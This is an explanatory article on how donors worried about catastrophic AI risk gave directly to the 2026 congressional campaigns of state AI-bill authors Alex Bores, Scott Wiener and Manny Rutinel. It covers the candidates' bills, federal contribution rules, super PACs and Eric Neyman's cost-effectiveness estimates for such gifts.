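# Direct contributions to authors of state AI bills running for Congress in 2026

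## Who are the candidates, and what is a direct contribution?

In 2026 several state legislators who had written or sponsored laws on artificial intelligence (AI) ran for the US House of Representatives. The most prominent were three Democrats: Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Donors who feared that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, many of them employees of AI companies, gave directly to these campaigns, within the federal limits that apply to every donor. Super PACs, outside groups that face no such limits, spent far more on the races, some to help the candidates and some to defeat them.

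A direct contribution, or "hard money", is a gift to a candidate's own campaign committee. In 2026 one person could give a candidate at most $7,000 this way, while a super PAC could spend millions. Direct contributions could therefore make a difference only if many people gave.

### The candidates and their bills

Wiener's bills came first, and Bores's followed from them. Wiener has represented San Francisco in the California Senate since 2016 and was known mainly for housing laws before he turned to AI. His first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024,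 objecting that it targeted models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. The bill, which is mostly about disclosure, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers of the models trained with the most computing power must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

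Wiener ran for Congress in California's 11th District, which includes all of San Francisco, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026). In November 2026, he won the seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, gives up in January 2027. His opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (CBS News, 2026).

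The veto of SB 1047 prompted Bores to take up the subject in New York. He has represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and used to be a software engineer. He once worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and says he left over its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

His bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. It required them to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December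 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline, so New York's law is still stricter than California's on that point.

Bores ran to succeed Jerry Nadler, a long-serving Democrat, in New York's 12th District, which includes the Upper East and Upper West Sides of Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member and former Nadler aide whom Nadler backed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

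Rutinel was born in Los Angeles, spent his first six years in the Dominican Republic, took a law degree at Yale and moved to Colorado in 2022. A committee that fills vacant seats appointed him to the state House the following year, according to The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary*. He fits the description "author of an AI law" less well than the other two candidates. The AI law he helped to pass, SB24-205, started in the state Senate, where Robert Rodriguez was its lead sponsor. In the House, Rutinel was "co-prime sponsor" with Brianna Titone, so they shared the job of presenting and defending the bill there. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), the record of a committee hearing on 4 May 2024, lists both as presenters and shows that Rutinel moved the two amendments the committee adopted.

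SB24-205 also differed in subject. It concerned discrimination by software that makes or shapes decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, while SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all concern catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause. According to the Colorado General Assembly's (2024) summary, a developer of such a "high-risk" system had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and was presumed to have done so if it met certain conditions, such as giving customers information about the system. People affected by a decision would have gained the right to an explanation, to correct wrong information and to appeal, according to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*.

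None of this came into force. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before its starting date of 30 June, with a "lighter-touch" law that begins on 1 January 2027. The new act relies mainly on notices to consumers, record-keeping and a right to ask for human review, as set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Two other representatives led it in the House, and the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists Rutinel as an ordinary co-sponsor. He was prime sponsor of six bills in the 2026 session, on subjects including homelessness, worker safety and gun tracing. Judging by their titles in the Colorado General Assembly's *Representative Manny Rutinel*, none was about AI.

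Rutinel ran in Colorado's 8th District, which stretches from Denver's northern suburbs to Greeley. He defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

### Two channels for election money

Every federal candidate has a committee that receives and spends the campaign's money and accounts for it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes campaigns' financial reports. On 20 October 2025, the day he announced his run, Bores filed the FEC's *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) and named "Alex Bores for NY" as his committee. A candidate and the campaign's staff decide what their committee buys, such as advertising, office rent or a pollster.

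The candidate controls this money, but the law limits each gift. An individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), and the limit rises with inflation every second year. The primary and the general election count separately, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), so the total is $7,000. Giving that much is called "maxing out". A donor can do it all at once, months before the primary, by marking half the money for each election.

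Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to candidates' committees. Companies may not, so when a campaign's report shows money beside the name of an AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, it came from the company's employees.

Under the FEC's *General contributions after a primary loss*, a candidate who loses the primary has no general election to raise money for, so the committee has 60 days to refund, redesignate or reattribute contributions for the general election. Redesignating a contribution moves it to another election, and reattributing it credits it to another person, such as a spouse. Both require the donor's agreement and room under the relevant limit. For a donor who had given Bores the maximum, the rule normally meant a $3,500 refund by 22 August 2026. Until the primary, a committee must also keep enough cash to cover any general-election contributions it has not spent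 on the general election. A candidate's fundraising total can therefore be much larger than the amount the campaign could use to win the primary.

Once a person's gifts to a campaign total more than $200 in an election cycle, the committee must disclose the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, along with the date and amount of each gift, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. Committees don't have to name donors who give $200 or less, though the FEC notes that some choose to list every donor.

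The employer column can be used to count how much a campaign received from the staff of a given AI company, but it has limits as evidence. Donors supply the information themselves, and a committee that gets no answer has to ask only once more. The form also does not record why donors gave. An engineer at an AI company who gave to Wiener may have cared about AI safety or housing, or may simply have been a San Francisco Democrat with money to give.

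The super PAC is the other channel. A political action committee (PAC) is a group that raises and spends money on elections, and a super PAC is formally called an independent expenditure-only political committee. According to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs. It may not give any of that money to a candidate, and the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* lists no exceptions to this ban. It can, however, make independent expenditures, which means paying for its own advertisements, mail and canvassing for or against a candidate, as long as it does not plan them with a campaign.

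This arrangement goes back to 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate does not raise the danger of corruption that a large gift to the candidate does. Two months later a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to groups that only spend independently, and held that the government could not limit gifts to them. People have long disputed whether such spending is independent in practice, and the rules have at least one large gap. In *AO 2024-01* (2024), an advisory opinion for a Texas group, the FEC decided that the scripts and leaflets of door-to-door canvassers fall outside the rules on coordination. An outside group may therefore plan canvassing with a campaign, although it may not give the campaign the data it collects for less than they are worth. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that litigates for tighter campaign finance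 rules, calls the opinion a "massive loophole" in *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing*.

Both sides of the argument over AI laws used super PACs in 2026. Leading the Future, a network funded by AI executives and investors, opposed Bores. Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, backed candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The difference in scale arises because the law limits contributions to a candidate's committee but not to super PACs. A supporter with $1 million to spend on Bores could give $7,000 to his committee and the rest only to outside groups. Matching a $1 million contribution to a super PAC would take 286 people, each giving a candidate the maximum for the primary.

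### Which election decides the seat

The three candidates faced three different kinds of contest, and a donor's $7,000 did a different job in each.

New York's 12th District is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary is all but certain to win in November. *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Lasher did so. Only registered party members can vote in a party's primary in New York, and the state holds no runoff for Congress, so in a crowded field a candidate can effectively win the seat in June with well under half the votes of one party's members. Money could therefore help Bores win only if his campaign had it before the primary. The second $3,500 from each donor could add to his early totals and make the campaign look strong, but he would hardly have needed it to beat a Republican if he had won the primary.

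San Francisco is just as safe for Democrats, and under New York's rules its race would also have ended in June. But California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, open to every registered voter, and the two with the most votes advance to November whatever their party. On 2 June 2026 those two were Wiener and Chan, according to ABC7's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026). Both are Democrats, as was the third-place candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti. He had put a "massive amount" of personal money into the race, according to Barmann's *Chakrabarti Concedes Race for SF's Congressional Seat* (2026); the contribution limits do not apply to what candidates give their own campaigns. Wiener then had to campaign for five more months against a serious opponent, and the general-election half of each maximum gift went into a contest he could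 have lost.

Colorado's 8th is one of the most closely divided districts in the country. Evans, a Republican, won it in 2024 by only about 2,000 votes. Rutinel first had to beat Shannon Bird, a former state representative, in the Democratic primary on 30 June 2026, and then unseat Evans, who had about $5 million in the bank, according to The Colorado Sun. Rutinel too needed both halves of the $7,000, and in November he needed the support of a very different set of voters.

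## Why did people worried about AI risk think these donations were worth making?

Bores began his campaign as an underdog, so anyone who gave him $7,000 in October 2025 was probably backing a candidate who would lose. The fullest public argument for giving anyway came from Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), published on 20 October, the day Bores announced his run, Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning. Neyman still called the campaign one of the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and he planned to give the maximum himself.

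Neyman wrote for his own blog and for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites used by much of the AI safety community. Many readers there choose between charities by estimating how much good each dollar does, and Neyman applied that method to an election. He estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning and how much good a win would do, and multiplied the two.

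### How far a donation moves the odds

Extra money changes the result of a primary only if the candidate would otherwise have lost narrowly. Neyman therefore started by estimating the chance of a narrow loss. He expected three serious candidates: Bores, Lasher and Erik Bottcher, a member of the New York City Council. He guessed that, on average, Lasher would get 35% of the vote, Bores 25% and Bottcher 15%, with the rest going to other candidates.

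A rough calculation of the chance that Bores would lose by less than one point assumes that the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points. The margin then has a 1 in 30 chance of being under one point. In a race that close, Neyman thought Bores had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of being the one who lost. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. Neyman also ran a simulation that drew vote shares at random around the same averages, and he adopted its result of 1.45%. Based on past primaries, he expected about 90,000 votes, which makes 1,000 votes slightly more than one point, so he put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

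Neyman also assumed that the campaign could win one more vote for every extra $300 it spent on advertising. An extra $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes, enough to reverse any loss by fewer than 1,000 votes. This would raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point.

This figure covers only the effect of advertising. Neyman argued that early money also helps by making a candidate look strong. Politicians and unions prefer to endorse someone who can win, because endorsing a hopeless candidate is a waste and having backed the eventual officeholder is useful. A large early total can attract those endorsements and may also persuade other possible candidates not to run.

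Political operatives had told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used the low end because operatives have a reason to hurry donors. He valued money that arrived by the end of 2025 at twice as much as money in 2026, and launch-day money at 2.5 times as much. He valued launch-day money more because campaigns usually publicise what they raise in their first 24 hours, and Bottcher had raised $683,000 in his. The end of the year mattered because a gift on 1 January would not appear in a public report until April. Dividing $190,000 by 2.5 and by 2 gives about $75,000 per point on launch day and $95,000 for the rest of 2025.

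Neyman then reduced his estimate of the benefit to account for the risk of provoking Leading the Future. He thought there was an 80% chance that the super PAC would oppose Bores even if Bores raised very little. In that case, an extra $1 million for Bores might lead it to spend $300,000 more against him. Neyman treated a super PAC's dollar as worth a quarter of a dollar given directly to a campaign early on, because super PACs cannot coordinate with a campaign and their spending does little to win endorsements. Given the 80% chance, the extra $300,000 would cancel about 6% of the benefit. He also saw a 5% chance that the extra $1 million would lead the super PAC to spend about $2 million on a race it would otherwise have skipped, which would cancel another 2.5%. He rounded the total up to 10%.

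That brought the price of one percentage point to about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025. At the launch-day price, a $7,000 gift adds about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,200 of changing who wins.

Neyman recommended giving the full $7,000, although half of it was for the general election. He attributed 50–60% of the value of an early gift to making the campaign look strong, which the second $3,500 did as well as the first. There was also an 80% chance that Bores would lose and the donor would get the second $3,500 back. Neyman therefore reckoned that the second $3,500 was more than twice as cost-effective as the first.

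### How solid the inputs are

Most of these numbers were judgements, including the vote shares, how widely they might vary, the bonus for early money and Leading the Future's likely reaction. The exceptions were the turnout figure, which Neyman based on past primaries; Bottcher's first-day total, which was public; and the estimate that Leading the Future might spend $2 million, which came from the record of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, in the 2024 congressional races.

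The cost per vote is the weakest input, and doubling it doubles the cost of a percentage point. Neyman started from $100, his usual rule of thumb for primaries that get little media attention. He tripled it because advertising in New York is expensive and because he expected the race to attract a lot of money, which makes each further dollar less useful. Of the $100 figure, he wrote, "Sorry, I don't have a good source." He based it on intuition and on numbers that experts mention casually, since most of the figures he found online were far too optimistic. He had checked it with people he trusted.

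He gave a 50% interval of roughly $40,000 to $170,000 for the launch-day price, meaning he thought the true figure was as likely to fall outside that range as inside it.

One reader on LessWrong thought the estimate sounded reasonable compared with what House campaigns raise. In 2023–24 the median new member had raised $2.4 million, roughly ten times the model's estimate of $190,000 for one point before any bonus for early money. This is a weak check because a campaign's total does not show how many votes the money bought. Someone replied that November contests between the two parties are much more expensive to influence, because most voters will stick with their party whatever they see on television, so one more vote might cost $2,500. On that guess, a dollar for the general election in a district like Rutinel's would buy about an eighth as many votes as a dollar for Bores's primary.

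### The value of a seat

The second half of the argument had even less data behind it. Neyman expected Bores to help in Congress partly through spending bills, which are so large that a single member can sometimes direct a small part of the money. A member whose first priority was AI safety could plausibly obtain $1 billion for it. Bores could also improve other people's AI bills. If the politics changed, perhaps under a new president in 2029, he could sponsor a federal equivalent of SB 1047.

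Perhaps half of the expected benefit came from jobs that Bores might hold after joining the House. Neyman estimated that if Bores reached the House, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. A commerce secretary, for example, could considerably influence an administration's AI policy.

To turn this into one number, Neyman multiplied four guesses:

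- Existential risk would differ by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government's decisions about AI were generally wise or generally unwise.
- Congress accounts for 10% of what the government does, weighted by importance.
- Having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- The result doubles to allow for what he might do in other offices.

The product is 0.02%, so electing Bores would cut existential risk by about 1 in 5,000. Neyman showed the working so readers could put in their own numbers, which can easily give a very different answer. Someone who thinks one new member out of 435 would make Congress 0.2% better on AI, rather than 2%, would estimate a tenth of the benefit.

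Even a reduction of 1 in 5,000 matters a great deal if the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. In that case, on Neyman's numbers, a launch-day gift of $7,000 saves about 1,300 lives on average, at roughly $5 each. Neyman did not do this calculation, but it shows why he thought the donation compared very well with giving outside AI safety, even for people who put no weight on future generations. A commenter similarly calculated that the campaign would cut existential risk by one hundredth of a percentage point for $4–5 million, far less than the $100 million the commenter had seen proposed as the bar for a good bet.

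Others doubted that Bores would push for the right policies. One reader had found social media posts in which Bores praised SB 53 as a way to "win the AI race" and called safety "the pro-innovation position". The reader thought the best hope was for governments to ban development of the most advanced AI until someone worked out how to make it safe. An average Democrat might go along with a ban if public opinion moved that way, but Bores, with his firmer views, might resist, and so could turn out worse than whoever would otherwise have held the seat. The reader conceded that politicians are under pressure to say such things and that Bores might still support a pause if one became feasible.

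The replies defended the idea that safety rules can help innovation. Companies that race one another can cause a disaster that sets back their whole industry, as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. A company may also welcome a rule that binds everyone, even if it refuses to take on the burden alone. These arguments answer the point about innovation but not the one about a ban. Donors who thought disclosure rules and safety plans were useful steps had good reason to value Bores highly, but those who thought only a halt would be enough had much less reason to.

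People also disagreed about whether the bills themselves had helped. Some critics argued that SB 1047 did more harm than good because it provoked organised opposition from the technology industry. Neyman leaned towards the opposite view, that its ideas survived the veto and shaped later bills such as the RAISE Act, but he was not sure.

A few people objected to relying on cost-effectiveness estimates at all. In an exchange about Neyman's analysis, one critic said that a community which promotes such estimates tends to make naive choices, because the estimates often leave out the most important questions. The critic was still glad to have read the analysis and had learned from it.

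### Comparison with other AI safety giving

Neyman's readers could have given the same money to research or advocacy, so the campaign had to be a better use of it. He argued that very rich donors had already funded most of the best projects in technical research. A win for Bores might also bring such research an expected $50 million or so a year in public money. Political donations have another advantage, which Neyman did not spell out. Contribution limits prevent a billionaire from funding a candidate's campaign account alone, so there is still room for people with $7,000 to give.

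For work on AI policy, Neyman compared donating to Bores with paying to train new specialists. He guessed that it costs $500,000 to $1 million to produce one person who makes a career of AI policy and would not otherwise have done so. At the launch-day price, raising Bores's chance of winning by a hundred percentage points would cost $8.5 million, enough for about ten such careers. Neyman used this figure to compare prices and did not think $8.5 million would guarantee a win. He thought ten ordinary careers were substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. He also thought donating to Bores was two to three times as good as the next best political donation, but he gave few details because most of the alternatives were sensitive.

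Neyman made a stronger claim in December 2025, writing that gifts to Bores that month were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants. He lowered this to about 10 times for donors who cared only about preventing AI from taking control from humans. Both figures were overall judgements, and he did not publish a calculation as he had in October.

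The gap between 25 and 10 comes from a view Neyman set out in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts. He put the chance that AI does not take over at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at only 20%. On this view, the product of the two is what matters. Raising the first by one point adds 0.2 points to it, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75, almost four times as much. Neyman thought Bores would help with the second because he seemed unusually competent and honest, qualities that matter in anyone who decides how people use powerful AI.

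One sceptical reader of that thread replied that it may be very hard to know what would make the distant future go well, but that they had at least some confidence in the goal of avoiding a takeover. Donors who shared that doubt would have relied on the lower figure.

### Why Bores ranked above Wiener

Wiener announced his campaign two days after Bores. Neyman wrote *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025) in less than 24 hours. In it, he rated a launch-day gift to Wiener at 75% of the value of one to Bores. He attributed 58 of those 75 points to the gift's effect on Wiener's chance of winning. Another 11 came from showing support for a legislator who had been through a hard fight over SB 1047 and might need to believe he would have support in the next one. The last 6 came from the possibility that a large fundraising total would encourage Pelosi to retire.

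Wiener's rating was lower mainly because Pelosi had not yet said whether she would run again. Neyman thought she was 60% likely to retire, though he said he was "kind of flying blind" on that number. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran. If he had been certain she would retire, he would have rated Wiener at 97% of Bores. Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November.

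Neyman still recommended Bores first. Wiener had passed important laws on many subjects, and Neyman expected him to put housing first in Congress, where it is harder to get things done and members have to choose which issues to focus on. He thought Wiener would be 70% as valuable for AI safety as Bores in the House, but 1.5 times as likely to rise to higher office. Overall, he estimated that electing Wiener would be 87.5% as valuable as electing Bores.

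Once Pelosi was out of the race, a donation would help either man about equally. Wiener had already raised $1 million and San Francisco voters knew him well, so extra money and endorsements would help him less. But advertising is cheaper in San Francisco, and extra support makes more difference to a candidate with a 45% chance of winning than to one with a 20% chance. Wiener could also expect a competitive race in November, so the second $3,500 was worth about as much as the first.

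Neyman later added that he had not accounted for Wiener leaving the California Senate if he won. Wiener could otherwise have served there in 2027 and 2028, the last two years before he reached his term limit, and might have passed more AI laws. Neyman considered this important but thought another effect he had missed almost cancelled it: if Wiener lost, he would return to the state Senate with closer ties to AI safety advocates.

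### Signals to other legislators, and animal welfare

Neyman also thought politicians would notice that legislators who write AI safety bills receive a lot of donations, and would then be more willing to write such bills themselves. He mentioned this effect in his case for Wiener but did not include it in the 75%. It would work to some extent even if the candidate lost, since the donations would still appear in campaign finance reports.

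A victory would be a stronger signal, but it was riskier to rely on. If Bores won despite millions of dollars of attacks, other legislators would have less to fear. However, he was more likely to lose, and Leading the Future could then take the credit and frighten them. A supporter who urged readers to help Bores in the last weeks before the primary made it a central argument that fewer politicians would dare to regulate AI if he lost. The supporter also called Bores the best politician in a generation, and a commenter objected that this was an extraordinary claim without evidence to match.

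Marcus Abramovitch, who commented on Neyman's October post, also wanted politicians to see that people who care about AI safety vote and donate as a bloc. That could make AI safety a recognised political issue, somewhat like environmentalism. He thought donors worried far too much that a public donation might hurt their careers.

Bores also appealed to many effective altruists because he cared about animals, whose suffering has long been one of the movement's main concerns. Neyman and Abramovitch both listed this among his attractions. Bores is a vegetarian and had led a request for state money to set up an alternative protein research centre. During the campaign he supported public funding for plant-based and cultivated meat, a ban on cruel cosmetic testing, and the repeal of "ag-gag" laws, which make it a crime to film abuses on factory farms. Two animal welfare groups endorsed him. Neyman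 also liked his plans to limit presidential power. The 1 in 5,000 figure doesn't include any of this, so a donor with these concerns had reasons to give even if Neyman's figures for AI were much too high.

### The April 2026 revision

On 27 April 2026, two months before the primary, Neyman published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He was more hopeful about the race than before but thought each dollar donated now had much less effect.

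| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's chance of winning | 20% | 30% |
| Votes from an extra $3,500 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Added chance of winning from $3,500 | about 0.04 points on launch day | a little over 0.01 points |
| Recommended gift | $7,000 | $3,500 |

The rise to 30% came mostly from a series of small changes, though *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* partly credits attacks by Leading the Future. The attacks had brought Bores favourable national coverage, and Neyman believed they had raised his chances. Prediction markets also gave him about a 30% chance. Lasher was still ahead. Most of the Democratic establishment supported him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had promised $5 million to support him.

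A donation now won fewer votes because there was much more money in the race, so each additional advertisement mattered less. Bores had raised somewhat more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending substantially more. Neyman had also become slightly more doubtful about campaign spending in general. Together these changes cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5. The race had stayed close, which made a very narrow result more likely and raised the value by a factor of about 1.5.

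The bonus for early money no longer applied either, because campaigns had no more quarterly reports to publish before the primary and a large total could no longer impress anyone in time. This is also why Neyman now advised donors to stop at $3,500. Without the bonus, the October price was $190,000 per point. Multiplying by 2.5 and dividing by 1.5 gives about $317,000 per point, so $3,500 buys 0.011 of a point.

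Neyman's original footnote described the April estimate as slightly larger than the October one, without explaining the changes. A reader, Vivek S, pointed out that $85,000 per point had implied a little over 0.04 points for $3,500, about four times the new figure. Neyman replied that he had meant only that a very close finish now looked more likely, and rewrote the footnote to list the changes.

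Each donation now did less to help Bores win, but Neyman valued a win more than he had in October. Friends who worked on AI policy in Washington had told him that members of Congress were being advised to avoid AI safety positions for fear of the super PAC Leading the Future. A win for Bores would make the group look like "a paper tiger". Bores had also made AI a main theme of his campaign, and the attacks had made him well known. Neyman now expected House Democrats to treat Bores as a leader on AI from his first term, and thought he was more likely to reach higher office. He still thought Bores's campaign was the most cost-effective place to donate to make AI go well, followed by Wiener's.

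One reader questioned the paper tiger argument, saying that if the attacks had in fact helped Bores, politicians who feared them were mistaken, and telling them so might be enough. Neyman partly agreed. He did not think legislators should judge the super PAC's strength by one result, but he expected them to draw a very different lesson from a win by 1% than from a loss by 1%. He added that attack ads are unpleasant for their target whether or not they work.

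### Whether direct gifts could matter beside super PACs

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued in *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that direct contributions help a campaign in a way that super PAC money cannot. In *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the same distinction to explain why AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, has been so much more effective than other political groups.

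A reader of Transformer questioned whether direct donations could match the influence of super PAC spending. Anthropic's employees had given about $880,000 to candidates by the end of March 2026, while super PACs had spent $25 million on races where AI was an issue. The reader wrote that direct money would have to be about 20 times as efficient to have the same influence, and asked whether that had ever happened. On those figures, the ratio is closer to 28. In Neyman's model, an early direct dollar is worth about four super PAC dollars and a late one is worth less than that, so the model doesn't support a factor as large as 20.

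Neyman asked how much one more donation would add, not whether small donors could match the super PACs, and a donation can be good value even when the other side has far more money. Heavy outside spending did weaken his case, though, because it made each extra dollar less useful. By April, it had more than halved the effect of a donation to Bores on the vote.

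## How did the donors organise?

Neyman published his appeal on launch day, 20 October 2025, along with a shorter notice that linked to it. Because he considered launch-day gifts so valuable, readers had less than a day to hear about the campaign, decide and donate. He had evidently prepared the appeal beforehand, since he had recently met Bores, had talked to policy experts who had worked with Bores, and thanked several people for their comments. A separate payment page for his readers was also ready.

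### The link and the first day

The payment page was on ActBlue, the online service that handles most donations to Democratic candidates. ActBlue's *Support Alex Bores* describes him as fighting for laws to "safeguard our democracy and promote AI safety". Neyman asked readers to donate through this page rather than the campaign's own website, because Bores would then know that they cared about AI safety. The link he gave on LessWrong also contained the code "lw", presumably so the campaign could tell which site a donor came from.

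The donation link mattered because the official form records a donor's employer but not their reasons for giving. One reader calculated that $1 million is only about 143 gifts of $7,000, so people worried about AI might make up a large share of the campaign's biggest donors. The reader asked whether to email the campaign to explain why they gave. Someone replied that Bores already knew, at least for gifts made through certain links.

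Neyman also advised donors on how to pay. On launch day he preferred ActBlue, because a cheque or wire transfer might take more than 24 hours and miss the first-day total. After that, he suggested considering a bank transfer, because ActBlue charges a 4% fee, or $280 on a $7,000 gift. By late December he had changed his mind. In a comment on *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, he explained that far fewer than 96% of the people who meant to make a transfer did so, because transfers were so annoying to arrange, and that campaigns were therefore losing more in abandoned gifts than they saved in fees.

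He apologised for asking people to decide on a $7,000 gift the same day they heard of it. He wrote that anyone who felt unable to judge the case that quickly should wait, even though the gift would then be about 20% less effective. He also warned people to consider whether a defeat might discourage them from giving to similar campaigns later. Several readers replied that they had given the maximum.

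### The career cost of a public gift

Neyman told readers to think about their careers before giving, because anyone can look up a political donation. He believed that the Trump administration was probably holding gifts to Democrats against applicants for some federal jobs. He imagined a donor, Bob, a junior AI policy researcher at a nonpartisan think tank in Washington who had never given to a candidate and might well want a government job in the next few years. Neyman thought Bob should probably not donate. But if Bob objected to the administration so strongly that he would find it hard to work there, Neyman thought he probably should donate, since he was unlikely to take such a job anyway. Neyman also advised AI safety researchers with no recent gifts to Democrats to give a lot or nothing, because $250 would do little for Bores and could still count against them.

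For readers who wanted a number, Neyman multiplied the chance that a donor would seek a federal job by the good they would do in it, as a fraction of the good of electing Bores. Under his rule, a technical researcher should give $7,000 if the result was below 2%. The threshold for a policy researcher was 1%, because he expected more discrimination in policy hiring. He guessed that a typical technical researcher had at most a 10% chance of seeking such a job and would do at most 3% as much good there as Bores in Congress, which gives at most 0.3%. For policy researchers, the decision was often close. The thresholds depend on two more guesses: a 50% chance that an administration would discriminate against such donors, and a 20% chance (40% in policy) that a donation would then keep an applicant from getting the job. Abramovitch argued that hardly anyone looks up other people's donations, but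 a reader objected that federal hiring is different.

### Appeals for Wiener and Rutinel

When Wiener entered his race on 22 October, Neyman posted a short notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, followed by a longer analysis the same day. Like the post for Bores, the analysis recommended giving $7,000 and had its own link to identify AI safety donors, but Neyman told readers to give Bores the maximum first.

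The career advice was also slightly different, because Wiener was challenging Pelosi, who was still one of the most powerful Democrats in the House. Neyman suggested that people whose federal policy jobs might suffer if they gave against an incumbent consider waiting until she announced her retirement. He offered to put anyone who was unsure in touch with an expert. When Pelosi announced her retirement, he immediately posted again for readers who had waited. In December he recommended both candidates to people planning their end-of-year giving.

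In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, Neyman addressed the possible concern that such requests would keep coming. He wrote that he knew of no one else comparable who might run in 2026, and that he might make two or three equally strong recommendations in 2027–28. He had made a similar appeal in 2024, when he encouraged support for Amish Shah, a Democrat running for the House in Arizona, mainly because of Shah's record on animal rights.

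Rutinel seems to have had no public appeal of this kind. The nearest equivalent was a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that mentioned him as someone the community should support, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The post cited his work on farmed animal welfare, not AI. AI safety donors had another reason to support him, because he sponsored an unsuccessful bill in 2025 to protect whistleblowers at companies that build the most advanced AI models.

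### Private advice and fundraisers

Part of the advice was private. In October Neyman invited readers to email him and offered to try to talk that same day with anyone who wanted to before giving. He also said some political opportunities could absorb hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from each person, and asked anyone who might give that much to write to him. These cannot have been gifts to a single campaign, given the $7,000 limit. In the Wiener post he recommended another AI safety champion running for Congress, but only as a "second-tier" donation and without giving a name. By April 2026, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* included a form for readers who wanted more detailed recommendations.

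The Bores campaign also went to the donors. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* reports that the campaign held a fundraiser in San Francisco in February 2026. By then Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people across the bay, had supplied 17% of his money, slightly more than all of Manhattan. City & State linked this to his background in technology and to West Coast networks such as effective altruism. Alyssa Cass, a campaign spokesperson, replied that with $10 million being spent against him, Bores was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it".

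Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy who was running for the same seat as Bores, also went to San Francisco to raise money, holding a fundraiser there with the comedian David Letterman. But Schlossberg had raised 41% of his money in Manhattan, compared with 16% for Bores.

### From money to votes

As the primary approached, the appeals began to include requests for time as well as money. In April, Neyman pointed readers to the campaign's volunteer form and guessed that calling voters or knocking on doors would win one vote for every five to ten hours. His estimate that month implied about $700 a vote, which made an hour of volunteering worth $70 to $140 to the campaign. He suggested that people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour volunteer instead of donating.

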